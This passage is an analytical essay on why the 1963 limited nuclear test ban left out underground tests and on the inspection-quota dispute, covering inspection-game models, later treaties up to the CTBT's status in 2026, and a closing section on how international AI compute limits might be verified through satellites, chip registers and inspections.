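For 60 events, it gives scores of −0.902 with three inspections and −0.771 with seven. If the tester could not see the inspections, the scores would be −0.900 and −0.767. Watching the inspectors therefore barely helps the tester, provided they choose events unpredictably. With three inspections, the inspector should visit the first of the 60 events with a probability of 4.9 percent, slightly below the 5 percent of a random draw.

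Dean was right that a state could not check anything after using its last inspection. But it did not need to save one until December, because a tester who could not predict when the inspections would run out would gain little by waiting. By the scores, neither quota offered much protection against a single test, either.

Waiting can also hurt the tester. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, give the example of a company that has 20 truckloads of toxic waste and can dump one in a river each day. An inspector can watch on only one of the 20 days. Disposing of a load legally costs the company half the penalty for being caught. The inspector should then inspect on the first day with probability one half, although doing so leaves the company free to dump for the other 19 days. Weapons designers with a schedule would be in a similar position to the company, because every event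 at which they held back would delay their programme.

Von Stengel extended Dresher's game to a violator who plans several violations and stops only when caught. The inspector's best strategy does not depend on how many violations the violator plans or on whether uninspected events were violations. This matters for a test ban because inspectors would usually not know whether they had already missed a test.

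His formula also shows how the effect of the quota depends on the punishment. Suppose that a government plans five tests among 60 events, and that being caught would hurt it as much as one successful test would help it. Its average net gain is 4.1 tests with three inspections and 3.0 with seven. If being caught would hurt it ten times as much, the average net gain falls to 2.5 tests with three inspections and 0.5 with seven. The four extra inspections were therefore worth most to an inspecting government that was ready to respond strongly to a violation.

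In these games, one side's loss is the other's gain, which does not fit arms control well. An inspecting government would rather no test took place than catch one, because catching one means the treaty has failed. Michael Maschler dropped this assumption in the 1960s and studied what happens if the inspector announces the odds of an inspection in advance and keeps to them. The tester then has no reason to cheat while inspections remain.

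If the inspector in the two-event game loses half as much from a test it catches as from one that escapes, von Stengel's equations give an average loss of 2/3 without an announcement. An inspector who commits to visiting the first event slightly more than one time in three makes waiting the tester's better choice, and the loss falls to about 1/3. The number of inspections is the same, so the gain comes entirely from the commitment.

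The American terms of February 1963 let the inspecting governments choose which events to visit, so they could follow intelligence tips. A government that announced fixed odds of inspection would have had to give up some of that freedom. It could have split its quota between random visits and tips, but a quota of three would have left few inspections for each.

### What inspections reveal

In practice, an inspection could also harm a host country that was complying, a possibility left out of the discussion so far. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms control needs enough openness to show that a country is complying, but not so much that its rival gains a military advantage. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the two countries cannot make a deal.

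They set this out in a model in which one country can arm in secret and the other tries to detect it. The first country will keep to an agreement without inspectors only if the expected punishment for cheating is at least as large as the expected gain:

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other country detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two countries save by having a deal, and the cheater can lose these savings. *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than under the punishment, *k* is the cost of the attempt, and *δ* discounts the future.

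When *τ* is high enough without inspectors, the countries can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. Their example is the naval treaties between the world wars. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report it. The same powers failed to limit aircraft and land forces, where inspection was necessary and would have exposed weaknesses. Britain did not want France to learn how small British stocks of war material were. The limited test ban is also a closed deal, since countries could detect each other's atmospheric tests from outside.

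Inspectors raise *τ*, but they also see things they were not sent to check. In a 1951 report on disarmament, the CIA warned that the more thorough the inspection, "the greater would be the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". In 1963, American analysts judged that the Soviet Union's main worry was that inspectors might find targets for an attack on its nuclear forces.

The argument explains well why the Soviet government offered no inspections in November 1961 and again in July 1963, but it explains less well why it would accept three but not seven. Under the American terms, four more inspections would have opened at most 2,000 square kilometres a year, less than a ten-thousandth of Soviet territory. The bigger step was from none to one, because any inspection meant letting foreigners into a place the Soviet government had not chosen. If three visits were tolerable, it is hard to see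 what secrets seven would have put at risk, unless Soviet leaders expected the West to choose events near important military sites.

A later treaty suggests that the way inspectors worked could matter more than how often they came. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections either. The 1987 treaty allowed more limited access. At one missile factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. In early 1963 the Soviet negotiators would not discuss procedures until the Americans agreed on a number, so neither side found out whether better safeguards would have made seven inspections acceptable.

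### "Adequate" verification as a political judgment

The probabilities also cannot determine what chance of catching a test is high enough. An article in War on the Rocks points out that both three and seven were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither number came from a technical expert. Foster conceded much the same to the Soviet negotiators in January 1963.

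Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* (1999) treats domestic politics as central to the problem. She follows the American debate over test bans from Eisenhower to Clinton and finds that the prevailing assumptions about verification made a stable agreement on significant limits harder to reach. Each treaty needed a coalition of people with different interests and ideas, who disagreed about what verification was for. For example, a senator who wanted certainty and a president who wanted deterrence could draw opposite conclusions from the same 47 percent figure.

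SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, observed that a technical problem "once solved is never unsolved", whereas détente can become confrontation almost overnight. Between 1958 and 1963 American seismology kept improving, while relations with the Soviet Union went through the U-2 affair, the Berlin crisis and the Cuban missile crisis.

Coe and Vaynman think accounts like Gallagher's leave out the underlying cause. In their view, domestic politics becomes a problem because the host country refuses monitoring intrusive enough to satisfy the other side's hawks. If the host did not refuse, the two governments could adopt whatever level of monitoring the most sceptical group demanded.

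This fits the Americans who mainly feared Soviet cheating, but not those who wanted to keep testing regardless of what the Soviet Union did, including the Joint Chiefs and many at the weapons laboratories. No amount of access to Soviet territory would have satisfied them. In this case domestic politics was a separate obstacle, and Gallagher's emphasis on it is justified.

### The case that the number was the obstacle

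Both governments behaved as if the number of inspections mattered, and it dominated the talks of January 1963. Chayes (2021), in *Arms Control and Verification*, writes that Soviet resistance to the seven inspections also held back talks on verifying limits on chemical and biological weapons.

It is also plausible that the number alone made the difference. Khrushchev offered two or three inspections in December 1962 because he thought, or said he thought, that Dean had already accepted that many. If the United States had agreed at once, he would have found it awkward to withdraw the offer. The two sides might then have worked out the procedures while relations were improving after the Cuban crisis.

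According to the Office of the Historian, Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten inspections, of which only two had to be in areas without earthquakes. The low figure could have come from a listener who remembered only the two, but this would not explain why a Soviet diplomat later repeated "eight to ten" to the Americans.

### The case that other disputes would have blocked a treaty

The United States lowered the number of inspections it asked for from 20 in 1960 to seven, but the Soviet Union never offered more than three. By the summer of 1962, Rusk had concluded that haggling over the number was useless when Soviet negotiators kept saying they would accept no inspections at all.

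Burr and Montford write that the Soviet side was not interested in any number except two or three, even though Foster had permission to settle for five. The evidence for this is incomplete, because Soviet negotiators ignored hints of flexibility but never received a formal American offer of five. Still, one would expect a government that wanted to close the gap to try to find out how far the Americans would go, and the Soviet negotiators did not.

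Agreeing on a number would have left most of the inspection procedure unsettled, including the search area and the make-up of the team. Seven inspections limited to places the host approved could have been less useful than three with free access.

The two sides had also disagreed about who should run the control system. In 1961 the Soviet Union rejected a single administrator and demanded a body of three. Khrushchev objected that the American plan would subject Soviet defence "to the will of a third party". After the talks resumed that November, Tsarapkin argued that general and complete disarmament had to come before inspection. The move to national monitoring networks in 1962 and 1963 made the dispute over who ran the system less important, but the American terms still included an international commission.

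Soldiers and weapons scientists on both sides had reasons to want more tests. Burr and Montford report that the Soviet military pressed Khrushchev to end the moratorium in 1961. That September a Soviet diplomat, Igor Usatchev, told an American colleague that his government was reacting to Kennedy's military build-up and to the more advanced American weapons programme. He said the United States had tested more than 100 weapons and the Soviet Union 70. Thompson thought Soviet designers wanted more sophisticated warheads that needed less nuclear material.

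The directors of the American weapons laboratories wanted to test both very large weapons and a variety of tactical ones. After the Soviet 50-megaton explosion in October 1961, Teller and his associates suggested considering weapons of up to 1,000 megatons. By July 1963, Khrushchev saw little need for further tests, but a comprehensive ban would have stopped them permanently, whatever the inspection quota.

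A lower quota would also have made the treaty harder to get through the Senate, since the Joint Chiefs already opposed the American terms at seven inspections. If Kennedy had accepted three or four to get Soviet agreement, he might have lost the senators he needed. There may have been no number that both Khrushchev and two thirds of the Senate would have approved.

Burr and Montford similarly conclude that even if the negotiators had compromised on the number, other problems would no doubt have prevented an agreement. Elsewhere they write that a comprehensive ban proved impossible because the two sides could not agree on how to carry out inspections, and that opposition from the Joint Chiefs would have doomed a treaty in the Senate. These explanations are compatible, since any one of these obstacles could have stopped a treaty. But the documents they collected are all from the American government,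 so their judgment is stronger on Washington than on Moscow.

### China

China gave both governments a reason to want a test ban. Its leaders had decided in the mid-1950s to develop nuclear weapons, and Kennedy and his advisers feared that a nuclear-armed China would threaten American security and gain influence across Asia. They considered several ways to stop China from getting the weapons, including military action, and decided that a treaty with the Soviet Union was the best one. They thought the two powers might even agree on joint action against China if it continued its programme after the treaty.

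American officials had reasons to expect Soviet interest. Sherman Kent of the CIA pointed out that if a nuclear-armed China attacked an American ally in East Asia, the Soviet Union would have to choose between watching the United States defeat China and joining the war. State Department analysts had suggested in 1958 that a test ban could also help Moscow resist Chinese requests for nuclear weapons. Others doubted that the Soviet Union could stop China's nuclear programme. Ray Cline, also of the CIA, wrote in October 1962 that Moscow was unlikely to gain enough influence to change China's decision.

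Kennedy told Harriman to raise the possibility of joint action over China's nuclear program when he was in Moscow in July 1963. Khrushchev did not respond to the hints, and argued that China would become "more restrained" once it had nuclear weapons. But Harriman believed Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China as a country that refused to cooperate on a popular cause. China's leaders saw the treaty the same way. Deng Xiaoping, who was holding separate talks with the Soviet leadership at about the same time, vigorously attacked its positions.

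Concern about China helps explain why both governments wanted an agreement that summer, but it gave them little reason to hold out for a comprehensive ban. A ban on atmospheric tests was enough to put pressure on China, which would be refusing a treaty that most countries supported. Inspections in the Soviet Union would not have added to that pressure, and China was unlikely to join either kind of treaty.

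A comprehensive ban might also not have lasted. China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964, 14 months after the limited ban was signed in Moscow. Under a comprehensive treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union would then have had to decide whether to give up all testing while China continued. American negotiators had wanted a right to withdraw for this situation.

### What Soviet records would have to show

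Most of the evidence about Soviet motives comes from letters, speeches and American records of conversations. Coe and Vaynman note that documents on internal Soviet discussions of arms control are harder to find. Four kinds of record would help determine whether the number of inspections was the real obstacle.

- **The decision to offer two or three inspections.** If Khrushchev had obtained his colleagues' consent to a treaty on those terms in December 1962, and the military had accepted an end to underground tests, the American demand for more could well have cost the two countries an agreement. If he made the offer expecting a refusal, a lower American number would have changed little.
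- **Instructions to the negotiators in early 1963.** A fallback figure of four or five would show that there was room for a compromise. Instructions to accept three only with tight limits on where inspectors could go would show that the procedure was a separate obstacle.
- **Plans for underground tests.** Preparations for a large programme in the spring of 1963 would suggest that the Soviet government did not expect a comprehensive ban, or did not want one.
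- **The withdrawal of the offer that July.** Khrushchev might have concluded that the Americans would never accept three. He might also have feared Chinese criticism for letting Western inspectors in, or decided that a limited ban gave him what he wanted without them.

The last of these would be especially useful because Khrushchev hardened his position just as relations with the United States improved, refusing to allow even one inspection. If the number of inspections had been the main difficulty, better relations in June and July should have made it easier to settle on four or five.

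## Whether leaving out underground tests helped or delayed a full ban

The UN General Assembly adopted a comprehensive test ban treaty in September 1996, 33 years after the limited one, and it is still not in force. Supporters of the limited ban see it as a first step that ended most fallout and built some trust between the two sides. Critics say it reduced the pressure for a full ban, because the public lost interest once the fallout stopped, while the weapons laboratories carried on testing underground. Burr and Montford accept part of each view. They call the limited ban "a significant international public health success", but add that it helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests "a routine event".

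### Fallout after 1963

Yearly strontium-90 fallout on the Northern Hemisphere peaked in 1963, after the record test series of 1961 and 1962, and had dropped by almost 90 percent by 1966. The average person's radiation dose from fallout also peaked in 1963, at about 0.11 millisieverts, or roughly 5 percent of the dose from natural sources. Radiocarbon, which forms when neutrons from an explosion hit nitrogen in the air, had nearly doubled in the northern atmosphere by about the same time. Its half-life is more than 5,000 years, so it later declined because the oceans and plants absorbed it.

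The treaty does not explain all of this. Strontium-90 deposits also fell by about three quarters between 1959 and 1960, during the moratorium, then rose about tenfold by 1963 because governments had resumed testing. Both superpowers had finished their large atmospheric series by the end of 1962, so fallout would have dropped for a while even without a treaty. The treaty's main effect was probably to prevent further series on both sides.

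France and China did not sign the treaty. China carried out 23 atmospheric tests between 1964 and 1980, and France carried out 46 in Polynesia between 1966 and 1974. Together these tests released about 30 megatons, around 7 percent of the energy from all atmospheric tests. The treaty therefore dealt with most of the problem of atmospheric testing, even without two of the nuclear powers.

Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973. That June the court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries' territory while the case was being considered. France tested anyway that summer and the next, then announced that it would move its tests underground. In December 1974 the court ruled that this promise was binding and that it had nothing left to decide. France tested underground in Polynesia until January 1996, and China tested underground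 until that July. Neither France nor China has joined the 1963 treaty.

### How much testing went on underground

The table splits the five main nuclear powers' tests into those conducted by the end of 1963 and those conducted later. "Open" means in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. Tallies differ slightly because compilers disagree about how to count simultaneous explosions and safety experiments.

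| Country | Open, to 1963 | Underground, to 1963 | Open, from 1964 | Underground, from 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 132 | 0 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| France | 4 | 5 | 46 | 155 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 23 | 22 |

The three original parties conducted about twice as many tests after 1963 as before, though over a longer period. Their annual rate fell after the surge of 1961 and 1962, but for the rest of the 1960s it was well above that of the 1950s.

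| Period | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | Average a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–58 | 188 | 82 | 21 | 36 |
| 1961–62 | 106 | 138 | 2 | 123 |
| 1964–70 | 314 | 110 | 3 | 61 |
| 1971–80 | 207 | 235 | 8 | 45 |
| 1981–90 | 149 | 149 | 10 | 31 |

The arms race continued underground, as Khrushchev had warned. The United States went from about 24 tests a year in the 1950s to 45 a year in the later 1960s, after the Joint Chiefs made an aggressive underground programme a condition of their support for the treaty. Underground explosions were much smaller on average, and all of them together released about 90 megatons, compared with some 440 megatons in the atmosphere. But small explosions were enough to develop the compact warheads that let one missile carry several.

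### Leaks across borders

The 1963 treaty also bans an underground explosion if its radioactive debris leaves the country. On 15 January 1965 the Soviet Union set off a nuclear explosion of about 140 kilotons at a shallow depth in Kazakhstan to dig a reservoir, and debris reached Japan. The United States asked for an explanation, and the Soviet government replied that the explosion had been underground and that too little material had escaped to count as a violation. The Americans did not pursue the matter, partly because they hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions themselves. Their own crater-digging tests also leaked, and monitors in Canada detected traces of one, Schooner, in December 1968.

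The worst American accident was Baneberry, a ten-kiloton test in Nevada in December 1970. The ground cracked and a radioactive cloud rose about three kilometres. The United States stopped testing for around six months and tightened its containment rules. Large leaks became much rarer.

The treaty's English and Russian texts differ, which made disputes over leaks from underground tests harder to settle. The English text forbids debris "to be present" outside the testing country's borders, so a few particles on an air filter could be a violation. The Russian text refers to fallout settling there, which suggests a larger amount. The governments never agreed on a minimum and mostly dealt with leaks through private diplomatic notes. In 1985 the Reagan administration formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty through leaks, but the United States did not withdraw from it. In 1987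 a Soviet test on Novaya Zemlya leaked material that reached Scandinavia.

The clause gave both governments a reason to contain their explosions better, but they could hardly enforce it against each other. Both had broken the strict English version and had little to gain from a precise definition.

### The flash of September 1979

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean between South Africa and Antarctica. A nuclear explosion in the air produces a double flash because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. Vela satellites had recorded the same pattern from dozens of known tests. This time the satellite's two light sensors gave inconsistent brightness readings, and American aircraft that searched for debris found none.

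A White House panel led by Jack Ruina, an MIT engineer, concluded in 1980 that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion. It suggested that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off fragments that reflected sunlight. The Naval Research Laboratory disagreed, citing underwater sound recordings, and later researchers pointed to traces of radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep. Most who believe it was a test suspect Israel, perhaps with South African help. Both countries were parties to the 1963 treaty, and neither has admitted involvement.

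This happened in an environment that the negotiators had included in the ban because they thought governments could monitor it from outside. If it was a test, the country responsible has escaped any penalty for 47 years. An inspection quota would not have helped, since there was only open sea to inspect. But the treaty had no international body to collect the evidence and give an opinion, so a government with diplomatic reasons to prefer an innocent explanation conducted the main inquiry.

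### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the first American–Soviet treaty on underground tests. It capped each test at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, which still let designers carry out most of the tests they wanted. Each side now had to measure the other's explosions as well as detect them, a requirement the 1963 treaty had avoided.

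Both governments said they would respect the limit from March 1976, but the United States took 16 years to ratify the treaty. During the Reagan administration, it stalled in the Senate amid arguments over whether the Soviet Union was cheating, according to *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection of articles from Arms Control Wonk. Many of the accusations came from analysts who estimated the size of explosions in Kazakh rock with a formula based on tests in Nevada.

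Meanwhile, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated again over a full ban from 1977 to 1980. The Soviet Union agreed to have ten unmanned seismic stations on its territory and to give up peaceful explosions, at least for a time. The United States and Britain accepted inspections that the host could refuse if it gave reasons, much like the "invitational" inspections that Arthur Dean had rejected in 1962. The three governments still disagreed about details, including a Soviet demand for ten stations on British territory as well. The directors of the American weapons laboratories urged President Carter not to give up testing. The talks lapsed in 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had damaged relations, and Reagan decided in 1982 not to resume them.

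Soviet attitudes to inspection changed most under Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1986, during a Soviet testing moratorium that lasted a year and a half, he let scientists from a private American environmental group set up seismometers near the Kazakh test site. In 1988 the American and Soviet governments ran a joint verification experiment, in which each measured a nuclear test at the other's site. The tests took place in Nevada on 17 August and in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

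The Americans favoured measuring the yield with a cable in a hole beside the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments on the surface time how quickly it shortens. A larger explosion crushes the cable faster, so these measurements give the yield without distant seismometers. Both sides also recorded the explosions seismically and could compare the results.

The governments then wrote new verification rules for the 1974 treaty. These gave each side the right to take such measurements at any test the other expected to exceed 50 kilotons. The treaty did not enter into force until 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test, because it took so long to settle how to verify the limit.

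### The Group of Scientific Experts

Seismologists made steadier progress because they did not have to wait for politicians. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide system for exchanging seismic data. Its scientists came from both alliances and neutral countries, and they kept meeting through the years when no government was negotiating a ban.

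It tested its designs in three large trials. In late 1984, stations in 37 countries sent summaries of their readings, such as arrival times and signal strengths. In 1991, participants also exchanged full recordings, which let analysts at the data centres check each signal themselves. The last trial began in 1995 with a prototype international data centre near Washington and ran continuously.

When negotiations on a comprehensive treaty began in 1994, the diplomats therefore had a working model. The treaty's network has 50 main and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, about as many as the 160 to 170 land posts that the Geneva experts recommended in 1958. This time the host countries run the stations but send the data to everyone. The network also has 60 stations for low-frequency sound in the air, 11 for sound in the sea, and 80 for radioactive particles and gases. With 16 supporting laboratories,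 it has 337 facilities in total.

### The 1996 treaty

Some governments first tried to extend the 1963 treaty itself. In January 1991 the parties held a conference in New York on amending the treaty to ban underground tests, but the United States and Britain made clear they would veto the change. The conference ended with a vote to keep working on the subject, with only those two countries opposed.

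By the autumn of 1992, the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia and France had stopped testing, and Congress had imposed a moratorium on American tests. France broke its own moratorium for a last series in 1995 and 1996. Countries without nuclear weapons had leverage because the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty came up for renewal in 1995. Its preamble repeats the promise in the 1963 treaty to seek an end to all tests. According to the joint statement *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (Arms Control Association, 2026), the parties agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely on the basis of a commitment to finish a comprehensive ban by 1996.

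The Geneva conference worked by consensus, but its negotiations ended on 9 August 1996 without one, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts. India had refused to agree. Supporters then took the treaty text to the UN General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion and allows on-site inspections without a quota. Its terms are looser in several ways than those the United States asked for in February 1963.

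| | American terms, 1963 | 1996 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections a year in one country | 7 | No fixed limit |
| Who decides | The United States and Britain, for Soviet events | 30 of the 51 members of an Executive Council |
| Largest search area | 500 square kilometres | 1,000 square kilometres |
| Largest team, without drilling staff | 20 | 40 |
| Time for the search | Up to six weeks | Up to 60 days, with a possible extension of 70 |

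No country can block an inspection alone, but a government that wants one has to persuade most of the council. This rule is a compromise on a question that the 1958 experts left open and that stalled the early talks.

### The comprehensive ban in late 2026

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty can enter into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it. By 24 September 2026, 188 countries had signed and 179 had ratified, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Ratifications from nine of the 44 are still missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents argued that it would make it harder to modernise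 American weapons and that other countries could cheat undetected, much as the Joint Chiefs had argued in 1963.

Most countries nevertheless behave as if the ban applied. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and only North Korea has tested since, most recently in September 2017. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said in *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the monitoring network runs provisionally and works better than the negotiators expected. But on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

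Inspectors can still practise. The test ban organisation held an exercise in Namibia's Erongo region from 10 October to 20 November 2026, with about 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Teams searched about 900 square kilometres for planted evidence, Hartman (2026) reported in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, took part. One group played the inspectors, while others played the inspected country and the governments that had requested the inspection, according to the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, in Kommersant's *"It Worries Me When States Contemplate a Return to Nuclear Testing"* (2026). The organisation held similar exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. Such exercises show whether a team can find evidence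 in an area this large, but not how a government with something to hide would treat the team.

The pressure to resume testing comes mainly from the nuclear powers' suspicions of each other. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the military to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department, not the military, tests nuclear warheads. The energy secretary soon denied any plan for nuclear explosions, and by late September 2026 there had been none. In a speech that month, *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Kimball said he believed the White House was still exploring its options.

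Russia has said it would respond in kind. Its envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said in November that it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia Will Take Measures if Nuclear Tests Resume, Ulyanov Says* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, had warned in August that any new test could prompt others and start an arms race, as Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*.

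Some proposals would reduce suspicion without waiting for the treaty. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American agency that runs the Nevada site, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let each other bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material without producing a self-sustaining chain reaction. In 2026 China raised the idea of reciprocal visits to nuclear laboratories in meetings with American officials, according to a CNN report cited in CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). Visits like these could build confidence, but a laboratory visit would not settle the American accusation that China held a nuclear test near Lop Nur in 2020.

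### What caused the 33-year gap

Some evidence supports the release-valve argument. Fear of fallout helped bring about the 1958–61 moratorium, when the three powers stopped underground tests as well as atmospheric ones. After 1963 public interest fell sharply. In American polls, the share of people who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 percent in 1959 to 16 percent by the mid-1960s. By then the United States was testing much more often than in the 1950s, but few people objected.

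However, the polls do not show that the treaty caused the change. The Berlin and Cuban crises had also passed, and the Vietnam War was occupying many of the same activists. Underground tests could still provoke protests. In 1971 thousands of Canadians demonstrated against Cannikin, an American test of nearly five megatons in the Aleutian Islands. Greenpeace grew out of the campaign against the test, which the United States carried out anyway.

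France did not join the limited ban and kept producing fallout. If fallout created pressure for a full ban, France should have faced more of that pressure than the superpowers. It faced years of protest and a court case, but responded by moving its tests underground, where they continued for another two decades. The United States and the Soviet Union might well have done the same without a treaty. The comparison is imperfect because most of the protesters were foreigners, but it suggests that anger about fallout was more likely to push tests underground than to end them.

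Leaving out underground tests probably did not prevent a comprehensive ban in 1963. The inspection dispute and opposition from the Joint Chiefs and in the Senate each stood in the way, and the realistic alternative that summer was probably no treaty. The exclusion is easier to blame for the delay after the late 1960s, when better seismology had solved much of the verification problem and the wish to keep testing mattered more. Governments that wanted new warheads could test them legally, out of public view and without contaminating milk with fallout, so delaying a full ban did them little political harm.

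Leaving out underground tests therefore probably made a long delay easier without being its main cause. The full ban came once the Cold War had ended and the nuclear powers wanted fewer new weapons. The limited treaty may have helped a little, since its promise to seek an end to all tests was repeated in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and gave other countries a basis for demanding a full ban in 1995. There is less evidence that the limited treaty built trust. The two superpowers observed it for decades, but the Reagan administration still accused the Soviet Union of cheating on the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests.

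Better evidence could distinguish between the two explanations. Each government's July 1963 plans in case the Moscow talks failed would show whether it meant to resume atmospheric tests or move underground anyway. Polls taken every few months in several countries could show whether concern fell after the Cuban crisis or only after the treaty, and whether it lasted longer in Australia and New Zealand, where French fallout was still arriving. Internal papers from the late 1960s would matter most. The release-valve explanation would be much stronger if they showed that officials rejected a full ban because nobody was demanding one. If officials instead rejected it because they needed the tests, and expected to hold out against any protest, leaving underground tests out of the 1963 treaty probably did little to delay a full ban.

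## Proposals to limit AI agreements to what can be verified

Like the negotiators of 1963, researchers who propose international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) have to ask what one government can check on another's territory. Most of their proposals concern the training of large AI models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train a model by running it on huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the numbers until it performs well. Inference is the later use of the finished model, for example to answer a question.

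The largest training runs use thousands of specialised chips in data centres that need a great deal of electricity and cooling. A few companies make almost all of these chips. Data and algorithms, the other main inputs to AI, leave much less physical evidence. Most proposals therefore limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. Researchers measure the capacity of a data centre in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip.

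In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft an agreement that limits training compute because inspectors could measure it. Compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. They write that they would rather limit what models can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which wants governments to halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans.

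### What outsiders can see without permission

Satellites can photograph a data centre without anyone's consent. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how small a data centre can be and still be identified this way. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for a building of its size. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found all the data centres above 10 megawatts and none below. At 1,000 chips the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

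The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. It also applies only if nobody is hiding the building. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government tried to hide one, outsiders could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Electricity records are of limited use for identifying data centres. A data centre uses power steadily day and night, unlike an office. Smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too. An outsider also needs the electricity company's cooperation or a spy to see the records.

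Sales records are a more reliable guide to who bought chips than to where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. In a separate survey of the largest data centres, Epoch AI located only 15 percent of the chips. New chips are easier to follow because few factories can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, produces almost all the advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine the factories need.

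None of this evidence shows whether the chips in a large data centre are training a new model or running an old one. Outsiders can still estimate how much training a country could carry out in secret, which depends on the largest site it could hide. The table gives the time needed to reach three possible limits, assuming each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the rate Scher and colleagues use.

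| H100-equivalents | Visibility from outside, without concealment | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Looks like an ordinary building | 4 months | 3 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Hard to distinguish | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Satellites usually find it | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Very hard to miss | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

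Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a set amount of computation. The limit was 10²⁴ FLOP in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. To break the highest limit within a year, a developer would need more than 30,000 chips, which satellites would probably reveal unless the developer made an effort to hide them. About 30 chips would be enough to break the lowest limit in the same time. A government that relied on outside monitoring would therefore have to accept a limit about a thousand times higher than a government that could send inspectors.

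### Registers, declarations and visits

Inspectors could count a country's chips if its government consented. The draft by Scher and colleagues would give each country 120 days to register every group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers. Governments would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

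Inspectors could visit data centres to confirm that the registered chips were present, untampered with, or switched off. According to MIRI's *Summary* of March 2026, which describes a review first published in November 2024, governments could start such visits almost immediately with current technology. Nuclear inspectors already do similar work. The obstacle is that governments would have to let foreigners into their data centres.

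A trusted computer could also check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second of the message being sent must come from less than 150 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists this as a new method the United States could use to enforce export controls, and suggests that export checks could serve as a trial for wider agreements. But MIRI warns that current chips are not secure enough to stop a well-resourced government from faking the reply.

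Companies that rent out computing power could report on their customers, as banks do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that this would miss organisations that own their chips.

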